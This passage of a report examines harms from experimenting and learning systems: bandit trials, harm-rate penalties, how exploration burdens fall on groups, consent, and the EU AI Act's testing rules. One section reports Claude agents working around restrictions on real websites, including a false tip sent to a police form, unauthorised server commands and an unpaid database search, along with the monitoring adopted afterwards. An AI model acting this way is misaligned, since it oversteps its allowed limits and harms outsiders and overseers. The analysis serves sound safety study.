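The researchers tested whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help or had only picked up chance patterns. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation. If the algorithm's estimates in the real trial looked like those from the simulations, what it appeared to have learned was probably due to chance.

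The evidence supported the lesson in one situation. Prompts seemed to help in the evening for people who had brushed poorly over the past week, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. The evidence also supported the conclusion that, at least in the morning, prompts did not help people who were already brushing for about 100 seconds, had opened the app the day before and had received more prompts.

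A third pattern failed the check. As the trial went on, the algorithm's estimates indicated more and more strongly that morning prompts helped people who brushed poorly, ignored the app and already received prompts nearly half the time. Similar estimates appeared in simulations where prompts had no effect. Without the check, designers might have carried this mistake into the next version and sent more messages to people who were not responding to them.

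The algorithm learned one policy for all participants because 140 decisions per person were too few to learn a separate policy for each. This could have hurt people who differ from the majority. In simulations that drew on the trial data, the shared policy had a slightly better average score for brushing quality than separate policies (69.7 compared with 69.4). A quarter of participants scored below 43.0 under both approaches, so there was no sign that the shared policy harmed those with the lowest scores. This does not rule out harm to particular individuals.

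Trella and colleagues left the main analysis of the health outcomes to a separate study. Their results show that an algorithm can learn from patients within strict limits and keep working through technical failures. But the possible harm was small from the start, so the trial doesn't show that the same safeguards would be enough for a riskier treatment.

### Agents that acted on other people's websites

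Language-model agents use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks on their own, and their actions can affect people who have never used the agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites and servers in ways the company had not intended.

Anthropic attributes most of these cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. As far as is known, the models were not choosing an inferior action to find out what it would do, so these cases were not exploration in the statistical sense. They resemble risky exploration in that a system took an untested action that affected people whom no reward or cost represented.

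The best-known case happened on 18 July 2026. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form to say it might have information about one of the cases.

Nobody acted on the tip. The police learned of the incident only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers. In their statement, they said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

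Choosing pages at random made the test more dangerous than it needed to be. It could select either a form for reporting a murder or a page of recipes, although a false entry would matter far more on the form. This method resembles the random trials of epsilon-greedy exploration. A person could have excluded police, medical and emergency websites in advance without knowing how Claude would behave on them.

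*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes other cases, in which Claude ran commands on a university's server and searched a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Claude also submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. The company notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

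Anthropic found most of the cases by searching transcripts of its tests, in a review that began in July. Rijo notes that the company did not say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often such behaviour occurred. The published cases show that these actions can happen, but readers can't use them to estimate the risk per task.

### Costs that nobody recorded

A safety limit that covered only the costs the operator recorded would not have prevented the false tip. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a form and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it damages the user's own files. A false tip earns the full reward and has a cost of 0, so it satisfies any limit on expected cost. A risk-averse objective has the same weakness.

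The operator could penalize the system for harming outsiders, but would need some way to detect the harm. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, so they could not have complained before then. Relying on complaints would also have missed the state agency's unpaid fee unless the agency noticed it.

In Philadelphia, the spam marking on the police website seems to have been the safeguard that worked, and the people at risk had to provide it themselves. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing Claude's training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

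Cutting off access strongly protects outsiders during those tests, but it also stops the company from observing how its models behave on real websites. Imitation websites can replace some of this evidence, although they may differ from real ones in important ways, as Cursor found when it tried to simulate users. The monitoring software is meant to make live testing possible again. Anthropic says the software blocked every case in the report, but the company already knew about those cases. A stronger test would use cases the software's designers had not seen.

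Anthropic is now extending its search to reinforcement learning environments where Claude has internet access. An unintended action there could have a lasting effect on the model as well as the website. If training rewarded submitting a form but not stopping, each false tip would make another more likely.

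## Which users do the guarantees leave unprotected?

A system can measure the right outcome, stay within its safety limit and still leave some users worse off than if it had never experimented. Most of the guarantees concern averages, so they allow harm to some people as long as others gain enough. They also don't control which groups are harmed while the system learns, or require users' consent. Newer methods can reduce harm to individuals and spread it more evenly across groups, usually with slightly worse average results. Consent depends on law and company policy, and the law covers few everyday product experiments.

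### Four patients and two decisions

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example in which a doctor must choose between surgery and medication for four patients at each of two steps. Surgery has the higher total outcome at both steps, so ordinary reinforcement learning would choose it twice. But at each step, surgery leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would have.

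| Policy | Total outcome | Harm rate, step 1 | Harm rate, step 2 | Average harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery at both steps | 18 + 12 = 30 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Surgery, then medication | 18 + 11 = 29 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The harm rate here is the share of patients who do worse than they would have done on medication, the reference action. For people in situation $x$, the harm rate of action $a$ compared with reference action $a'$ is

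$$HR(x; a, a') = P\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\big),$$

where $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$ are the outcomes the same person would have under each action.

A conservative bandit with medication as its default would allow surgery at both steps, because surgery never lowers the total. A limit on each action's average outcome would also allow it. Neither rule accounts for the fact that half of the patients lose each time.

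Switching to medication at the second step halves the average harm rate and lowers the total by only 1. But at least one patient would have done better with a second operation, and the harm rate leaves out that loss because it measures harm relative to medication, the reference action. The measure therefore favours the reference action, much as a conservative bandit favours its default.

### Why records can't show the harm rate

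Suppose a very large randomised trial finds that the usual treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and a new one cures 60 per cent. The new treatment may cure everyone the usual one would have cured, plus another 10 per cent, in which case its harm rate is zero. Or the 40 per cent it fails to cure may all be people the usual treatment would have cured, in which case its harm rate is 40 per cent. Both cases produce the same trial results, because each patient receives only one treatment.

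To calculate a harm rate, researchers have to assume how each person's two possible outcomes are related. Li and colleagues use a correlation, $\rho$, between the two outcomes among people with the same recorded characteristics. If outcomes are normally distributed, the harm rate is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r' - r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2\rho\sigma\sigma'}}\right),$$

where $r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of outcomes under the new action, $r'$ and $\sigma'$ are the same for the reference action, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

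Suppose a health app's usual message gets users to walk an average of 10 minutes a day and a new message raises this to 12, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes in both cases.

| Assumed correlation between a user's two outcomes | Harm rate of the new message |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0 | 24% |
| −1 | 31% |

Every user walks exactly two minutes more if the correlation is 1, but nearly a third of users do worse if it is −1, meaning that the people who walk most under one message walk least under the other. More participants would not help the operator tell which correlation is correct. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a range of plausible correlations.

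If a user's response stays fairly stable, an app can learn more by sending that user different messages on different days, but a surgeon can't try different versions of an operation on the same patient.

### Penalising harm

Li and colleagues' method learns from past records and works as follows:

1. It estimates the average and spread of outcomes for each action, given the patient's condition.
2. It uses these estimates and an assumed correlation to calculate each action's harm rate.
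3. It subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the harm rate, from each recorded outcome.
4. It learns a policy from the adjusted outcomes with fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that values an action by its immediate result plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

In the example, surgery at the second step is worth 12/4 = 3 per patient and medication 11/4 = 2.75. Surgery's harm rate is 1/2, so its adjusted value is $3 - \beta/2$. Medication becomes the better choice once $\beta$ exceeds 0.5.

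Under certain assumptions and with enough data, the policy's total harm provably approaches that of the best policy for the chosen penalty. If the penalty is small, even the best policy may harm many people.

The first test of the method used 1,000 simulated people with 20 decisions each. The method caused less harm than a version without the penalty, the policy that had produced the data, and random choice, and it had the second-best outcomes of the four. The test could measure harm directly because the simulation generated both possible outcomes for every person.

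The second test, on HIV treatment, used data on 8,916 synthetic patients, although the paper calls the data real-world. The policies chose among four groups of drug combinations, one of which was the reference. The ranges below cover assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Estimated outcome (higher is better) | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.1 | 27% |
| $\beta = 3$ | 5.3–5.7 | 12–13% |
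| $\beta = 5$ | 5.1–5.2 | 8–11% |
| $\beta = 7$ | 4.9–5.1 | 7–8% |
| Existing treatment in the data | 3.3 | 38% |

The penalty reduced the estimated rate of harm by 51 to 76 per cent and worsened the estimated outcome by 6 to 19 per cent. But the harm estimates come from the same formula that the method used in training. If the formula is wrong about which patients would have done better on the reference drugs, the estimates will be wrong in the same way.

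The results may also understate how much the assumed correlation matters. The reported harm rate for the policy without a penalty is 26.8 per cent at all three correlations, although the formula would normally give a different rate for each.

The method also can't distinguish between two patients with the same recorded characteristics, so it has to recommend the same treatment for both, even if surgery would help one and harm the other. No choice of $\beta$ can protect the second patient without denying surgery to the first, but a test that predicts who will react badly to surgery could.

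### How one group can make learning worse for another

A system's losses can also depend on who else uses it. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a navigation service that doesn't know which of two bridges is faster. The majority, 95 per cent of users, can reach only the top bridge. In the minority, one in 20 users can reach either bridge and the rest can reach only the bottom one.

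Suppose the service uses an upper confidence bound rule, which favours options with few trials. The majority provides plenty of data on the top bridge, so the rule sends minority users who have a choice over the bottom one. If the service had only minority users, most of its data would come from the bottom bridge, and it would send those same users over the top bridge.

| Faster bridge | Minority's regret if the service has all users | Minority's regret if it has only minority users |
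|---|---|---|
| Top | Grows with $\sqrt{T}$ | Stays below a fixed level |
| Bottom | Stays below a fixed level | Grows with $\sqrt{T}$ |

Here $T$ is the total number of users. The majority's data make the service worse for the minority when the top bridge is faster, and better when the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can match the better result in both rows, even if it ignores the majority's data.

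The loss in this example comes entirely from the learning process. The groups' interests don't conflict, since everyone who has a choice wants the faster bridge.

However, the effect is small. In the theory, the bridges differ in reward by $1/\sqrt{T}$, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a million users, that difference is 0.001, and only about 2,500 people have a choice of bridge. Even if the service sent all of them over the slower one, their combined loss would be about 2.5.

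Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" because it depends on a fixed number of users. They find that if the bridges stay the same and the number of users grows without limit, one group's presence can't make another worse off. This long-run result doesn't rule out losses for the minority users who arrive early.

### When varied users make trials unnecessary

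Raghavan and colleagues also describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. A greedy rule avoids this burden and can work well if users and options vary enough.

In one model, each option has a list of features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights that are the same for all users. Each option's features all vary slightly at random from user to user. For a navigation service, the features might be distance, hills and traffic lights. If routes vary slightly in all of these from user to user, every trip provides some information about every feature, including those that matter most on routes the service rarely recommends.

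Under these conditions, a greedy rule that updates in batches does almost as well as any other algorithm on the same problem. Its regret grows no faster than about $T^{1/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for the usual worst case. For a million users, those figures are 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The harm that a majority can do to a minority's learning also nearly disappears.

The two-bridge example doesn't meet these conditions, because a trip over one bridge provides no information about the other. A new drug may not meet them either, since data on existing drugs may not reveal its side effects. And if a minority of patients react differently because of a gene that nobody has recorded, the assumption of shared weights fails, however varied the others are.

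### Who should do the exploring?

When a system needs trials, minimising total regret can put all of them on one group. Baek and Farias show this with an example of two patient groups and three treatments. Both groups can take treatment 1, which is the worst of the three, though this is unknown at first. Only group A can take treatment 2, and only group B can take treatment 3.

Suppose the treatments' average outcomes are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, and the system already knows the last two. Trying treatment 1 then worsens the outcome by 0.1 on average for a group A patient and by 0.4 for a group B patient. The least harmful way to learn that treatment 1 is worse is to try it only on group A. Group B can then use the results without any loss to its own patients.

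Group A bears the whole burden of exploration because its alternative treatment is worse, so its patients lose less from each trial. Baek and Farias proved that, under broad conditions, regret-minimising policies place this burden on "disadvantaged" groups whenever possible.

Their remedy is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. Each group's gain from sharing information is how much lower its regret is than it would have been in a separate system, and the solution maximises the product of these gains. If one group gains nothing under a policy, the product is zero, so that policy is not chosen when both groups can gain.

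The next table applies the rule to this example, assuming normally distributed outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. The figures are long-run regret in multiples of $\ln T$.

| Arrangement | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Lowest total regret | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 19.4 | 2.5 | 21.9 |

Under the bargaining solution, group B does a few of the trials and gives up half of its gain. Total regret rises by about 9 per cent. Group A still bears nearly 90 per cent of the regret because it would have needed many trials in a separate system too. The rule divides the benefits of cooperation but doesn't make up for group A's poorer options.

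Baek and Farias also tested their approach on real data about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with patients grouped by race and age. It shared the gains more evenly between groups than minimising total regret did, and total regret was only slightly higher. An operator using it has to decide which groups matter and record who belongs to them. The calculation doesn't account for differences in regret within each group.

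### When a group gets too few trials

Excluding a group from trials to protect its members can harm them later, because doctors or designers then know less about what works for them. Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022) report in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* that women have notably more adverse drug reactions than men, but few trials examine differences between the sexes. Vaccine trials have historically excluded pregnant women to avoid harming the fetus, which has often left them and their babies unprotected against serious infections.

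Chouldechova and Roth (2018) raise a general problem in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*. If doctors consider it immoral to give any patient a treatment they believe is inferior, learning slows down, and that may be unfair in other ways.

Bandit algorithms can have the same effect because they try actions less often when those actions seem worse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 participants have a rare condition, and the algorithm soon gives 98 per cent of all participants the new treatment. Only about two people with the condition then receive the old treatment, too few to show whether it suits them better.

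Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Beyond ATE*, warn that focusing too much on limiting losses during an experiment can leave minority subgroups under-studied. Their algorithm first divides people by their characteristics and stops testing in each subgroup once it has identified the better treatment. It then gives a small share of each subgroup the other treatment, to measure the difference between the two more accurately.

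One argument is that the best designs naturally spread losses across subgroups. Suppose one treatment is clearly better for half of the participants, and the two treatments are nearly equal for the other half. An ordinary bandit algorithm incurs most of its regret in the second half, where the better treatment is hard to identify. The experimenter could allow as much regret in the first half without changing the rate at which total regret grows.

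But the actual total regret would double. With a million participants and one recorded characteristic, the theoretical regret in the difficult half is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Matching that regret in the easy half would add another 10,000. If the clearly better treatment is better by nearly the full 0-to-1 scale, about 10,000 people would get a treatment that the experimenter already knows is much worse for them.

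*Beyond ATE* also proves that every setting of its algorithm leads to about equally good treatment choices after the experiment, so the extra trials mainly improve the estimate of how large the benefit is. That may justify them if the worst outcome is a less convenient app screen, but they would be hard to defend for a serious disease.

A fixed split between treatments can also harm participants. In a trial of the drug AZT, 239 pregnant women with HIV received the drug and 238 received a placebo. In the AZT group, 16 newborns had at least one positive HIV test, compared with 52 in the placebo group. According to Chien and colleagues, later researchers found that a suitable adaptive design could have saved 11 newborns without much loss of efficiency. But adaptive designs are unfair to people who join early, because those who join later are more likely to get the better treatment.

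### Did users agree to take part?

Clinical researchers have to justify exposing people to these risks. Chien and colleagues describe a widely cited framework that requires, among other things, social value, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review and informed consent. Researchers submit a detailed protocol to regulators and ethics committees before a trial begins. There must also be genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better, a condition called clinical equipoise. The patients in the dental trial had protections like these.

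Product experiments usually have far fewer formal safeguards. The best-known dispute followed a 2014 paper by Adam Kramer of Facebook with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid either some positive posts or some negative posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts.

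The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Cornell University's ethics board decided that the project didn't fall under its programme for protecting research subjects, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook was not bound by the US federal rules on human research. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

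The average effect was tiny, about one word in a thousand, but an average can't show whether the change affected a few vulnerable people much more strongly. An ethics committee might have asked the researchers to exclude people in distress or watch for signs of harm, and asking for consent would have given everyone else a chance to refuse.

People may also object to an experiment even when the harm is only financial. In 2000, Amazon randomly varied DVD prices to learn how demand responded. *Beyond ATE* describes a severe backlash when customers discovered they were paying different prices for the same DVD.

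### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires consent for some tests. It exempts most research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions (provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 60 sets the conditions for testing high-risk AI systems on real people outside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment run by a public authority. The company must submit a testing plan to the national authority, obtain approval and register the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved. A test can last six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard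 the system's decisions. The company must report any serious incident and either fix the problem, suspend the test or end it.

Article 61 requires freely given, informed and documented consent before someone takes part in a test. The company must explain the test's purpose, its length and any likely inconvenience. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their personal data. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement when asking for consent would make the test impossible, but they must not harm the people involved.

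These rules are fairly close to those for clinical research, but they apply to few of the systems this report has discussed. The original version of Article 60, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as AI for hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing. That list doesn't usually include ordinary coding assistants, video recommenders or general chatbots. Article 60 also covers only tests done before a system goes on the market, so it wouldn't normally apply to an A/B test of an update to an existing product.

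The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Most of the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

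The timeline doesn't list Articles 60 and 61 separately. They belong to the Act's chapter on innovation, which the timeline doesn't show as postponed, so they appear to have applied since 2 August 2026.

The amendments also widened real-world testing. The new *Article 60a* lets member states allow tests of high-risk AI in products covered by Section B of Annex I, which includes cars, trains and aircraft. Each participating state must adopt a framework for these tests, and the company must agree a testing plan with the relevant authority.

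Article 60a keeps most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but drops the requirement that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. That requirement would be difficult to meet on a road, because nobody can reverse a car's decision after it has hit someone. The consent rule covers test participants, so it probably gives little protection to a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car.

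### Is an untested release any better?

Companies can reply that they often change their products without a controlled test. An untested change exposes every user to it and provides no reliable evidence about its effects. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for cases where people object to an experiment but would accept either version if the company gave it to everyone.

This reply is strong when the company would otherwise release the change to everyone. Suppose a redesign harms one user in 100 on a service with a million users. Testing it on 5 per cent of them harms about 500 people, while a full release harms 10,000. The test reduces harm only if it detects the problem and leads the company to withdraw the redesign.

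The argument also applies to Facebook to some extent, because the company was already using an algorithm to decide which posts people saw. Nobody had agreed to that selection or knew how it affected their mood. But the argument is much weaker when researchers expose people to something that nobody plans to offer as a product, because cancelling the experiment would spare people the exposure altogether.

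Even when a test is better than an untested release, the company can ask for consent. If it asked about every minor change, such as a button's colour, users would tire of the requests and might start agreeing without reading. It could instead ask only when a trial might seriously affect someone's health, money or safety, and let people who refuse keep the existing version. The trial would then include only volunteers, who may differ from other users, so a harm to people who declined could still appear after the full release.
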